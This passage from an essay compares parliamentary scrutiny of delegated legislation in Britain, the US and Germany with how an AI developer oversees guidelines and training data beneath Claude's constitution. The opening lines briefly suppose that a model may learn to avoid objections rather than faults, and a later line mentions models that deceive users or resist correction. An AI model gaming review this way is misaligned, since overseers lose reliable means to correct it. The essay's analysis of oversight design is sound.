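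That last effect would be valuable to an AI developer, but it depends on the author caring about criticism. A department that has to explain itself in public may draft its next rules more carefully. A model learns from review only if the developer uses the results to train it, and it may then learn to avoid objections rather than faults.

### The warnings of 2021

Both Lords committees published their reports on November 24, 2021, and argued that power had been moving from Parliament to ministers long before Brexit and the pandemic. They objected to delegating decisions that Parliament should have made itself, not to delegation in general.

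The committees' main example was the *skeleton bill*, a proposed Act that contains so little policy that the real decisions are left to later instruments. Parliament can amend the bill but not the instruments, which contain the substance. The committees also criticised *Henry VIII powers*, which let ministers use an instrument to change or repeal an Act. The name refers to the king's reputation for ruling by decree.

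The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee was even more disturbed by what it called disguised legislation, in which ministers used guidance, protocols and similar documents to impose requirements, often without any parliamentary procedure. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee described a related problem from the first lockdown. Government guidance told people that they could exercise outdoors only once a day, but the regulations contained no such limit. People therefore believed the law was stricter than it was, and Parliament had seen only the regulations, not the guidance.

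Parliamentary scrutiny weakened further when ministers made rules quickly. By July 5, 2021, ministers had laid 461 coronavirus instruments before Parliament, 54 of which took effect before Parliament received them. Of the 327 that followed the negative procedure, 188 broke the convention that an instrument should wait 21 days before taking effect. Ministers revoked several urgent instruments before anyone had debated them. The pandemic made some haste unavoidable, but the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee noted that ministers had also rushed instruments that weren't urgent.

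The committees themselves accept much of the case for delegation. In its first report, in 1993, the committee on delegated powers acknowledged that Parliament couldn't scrutinise the growing mass of detail if it were all in Acts, and that it would be impossible to pass a new Act for every small change. A vote by 650 MPs adds little to a decision about the format of a form. The argument is convincing for that kind of detail, but it doesn't justify leaving the policy out of an Act.

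Evidence from senior officials suggests why policy slips into instruments anyway. The head of the civil service's policy profession told the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee that departments compete for parliamentary time, so when they want to change something, they always ask whether an existing power would let them do it by instrument. Parliament's limited capacity pushes decisions toward the route with the least scrutiny. The same could happen at an AI company. If changing the written principles takes months of meetings but approving a new batch of training data takes one signature, staff who want to change the model's behaviour will be tempted to do it through the data.

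### Reform since 2025

In evidence that Parliament published in February 2025, the Hansard Society (2025) called better scrutiny of legislation, especially delegated legislation, the top priority for reforming Commons procedure. It had earlier proposed that Parliament and the government agree on a list of matters that instruments should never cover, and that a single procedure apply to all instruments. Under that procedure, Parliament would see each instrument before deciding how closely to examine it. At present, the level of scrutiny is usually fixed in the parent Act, perhaps decades before anyone writes the instrument. Deciding later would direct effort better, but someone would have to sort the instruments.

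Actual changes have been more modest. After the joint committee published earlier results by department, the government asked departments to review their quality checks. The House of Lords Procedure and Privileges Committee's *7th Report* (April 2026) proposed trialling a weekly sitting of up to three hours for delegated legislation alone. It also proposed limiting debates on instruments in the main chamber to 60 minutes, or 90 or more in exceptional cases.

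The plan would increase the total time available but limit the time for any one instrument. Westminster Brief's *Procedure and Privileges Committee* (2026) records the debate on it. Baroness Bennett recalled that the Lords had spent three or four hours on the order banning the group Palestine Action, and she worried that a time limit could shut down debate on the most important instruments. The committee's chair replied that the committee only wanted to make the timetable more predictable, and that the House would review the trial in spring 2027.

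### An American veto and a proposal to require votes

The US Congress can cancel any agency rule through a process much like the British negative procedure. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies must send new rules to Congress, and major rules normally can't take effect for at least 60 days. A rule is major if, for example, it affects the economy by $100 million or more a year. To cancel a rule, Congress passes a resolution, which a minority in the Senate can't block by prolonging debate. The resolution then needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Once a rule is canceled, the agency can't issue substantially the same rule again without a new law.

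Agencies issue roughly 3,000 to 4,000 rules a year. Congress overturned 20 in the Act's first 28 years and at least 16 more in 2025. That is more often than Parliament rejects instruments, but the timing makes it weaker evidence of scrutiny. The first 20 cases all date from 2001, 2017–18 or 2021, after the presidency changed parties, and the 2025 cases followed another such change. Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own agencies' rules, so the Act has mainly helped new administrations undo their predecessors' last rules. It does little about a badly made rule that the current president supports.

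The proposed REINS Act (Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny) would reverse the default for major rules, so that they took effect only if both chambers and the president approved them, with an exception for emergencies. The House passed versions in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but the Senate has never passed one. Supporters argue that elected politicians should answer for rules that cost the public so much. Opponents reply that Congress lacks the time and expertise, and that good rules would fail because Congress never voted on them.

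The objection about time is stronger for reading than for voting. If agencies issued 100 major rules a year, each chamber could probably find the 100 hours needed to debate every one for an hour. But a major rule can run to hundreds of pages and rest on thousands of pages of technical evidence. Members who hadn't read any of it would vote on their party's advice, and the rule would gain authority without much scrutiny. Agencies would also have a reason to split a large rule into several that fell below the threshold.

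### The German test for what parliament may delegate

German law limits delegation when parliament grants the power. Article 80 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires any statute that lets ministers make rules to specify the content, purpose and extent of that power. The Federal Constitutional Court has added the *essential-matters doctrine*, under which parliament must settle essential questions itself, especially those that affect basic rights.

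The court's decisions give some idea of where the line falls. In 1977 it held that legislators had to decide whether schools would introduce sex education, but could leave the details of teaching to school authorities. In 2003 it held that a German state couldn't refuse to employ a teacher for wearing a headscarf unless a statute provided a clear basis for the ban.

A 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar is closer to the problem of fast-moving technology. The court treated the basic decision for or against nuclear power as essential, and found that parliament had made it. But the court allowed the statute to require precautions that matched "the state of science and technology" without listing them. It reasoned that a fixed list would go out of date and might protect people less well than a standard that regulators kept current.

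This approach sorts decisions by subject, which reduces the load without relying on anyone to read everything. Critics complain that "essential" has no precise meaning, so in practice the court decides case by case. A developer could still use the idea by requiring people to decide whether a model may ever deceive its users or resist correction, while letting an AI system handle the wording of polite refusals.

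The harder problem is that subject matter is a less reliable guide to which rules are essential in training data than in law. A rule about reactor cooling doesn't alter the rules on headscarves, but training a model on a minor rule about recommending professional help might, as Anthropic fears, change the model's wider character. People might not discover until after training that the rule was essential.

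### Claude's constitution as a parent Act

Claude's constitution ranks above Anthropic's more specific guidelines, as an Act ranks above an instrument. A reviewer of a new guideline or batch of training data can first check whether it stays within what the constitution allows, as the joint committee checks an instrument against its Act. This check is quicker than judging whether the revision is wise, and two reviewers are more likely to agree on the result.

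The question is more useful when the higher text is specific. If an Act caps a fee at £50, an instrument that sets it at £60 is easy to spot. A constitution framed in terms of good judgment and good character is more like a skeleton bill, because it is compatible with a wide range of guidelines, including some that the people who wrote it would dislike. Anthropic has a defensible reason for writing its constitution this way, since detailed rules can generalise badly, but this leaves more of the real decisions to the lower levels, which people have less time to read.

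British courts can also strike down an instrument that exceeds ministers' powers, whether or not Parliament noticed the problem. In 2023 ministers used an instrument to widen police powers over protests that cause "serious disruption", by defining "serious" as "more than minor". The Lords had recently rejected the same change when the government tried to add it to a bill, but both Houses let the instrument through. The campaign group Liberty challenged it in court. In 2024 the High Court ruled that the ministers had exceeded their power, because "serious" could not mean "more than minor", and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2025.

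Nobody can bring a comparable case about an AI revision. If a guideline defined "honest" as "not obviously false", Anthropic's own staff would have to notice the conflict with the constitution, and Anthropic would decide whether it mattered. The contrast with Parliament is only partial, since a British government with a large majority can usually get Parliament to grant whatever powers it wants. But the government can't choose the judges who hear the case, and anyone with a sufficient interest can bring one.

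Liberty could sue because it could read the instrument. The government publishes statutory instruments online, and those laid before Parliament normally come with a plain-English memorandum. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their main principles, but they don't publish every guideline or the conversations they train their models on. Full publication could expose private data and help people get around a model's safeguards. Publishing training data would also be less useful than publishing law, because a reader can't tell from a million conversations what a model will learn. Outside reviewers with confidential access could examine some of the material, but they would be as short of time as the developer's own staff.

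A minister who abuses a power can also lose it. The prime minister can dismiss the minister, voters can remove the government, and Parliament can repeal the parent Act. When ministers leave office, their instruments stay on a public list, and a successor can revoke them one at a time. A developer can withdraw a model just as easily, but can't remove, one at a time, the lessons later models have learned from it.
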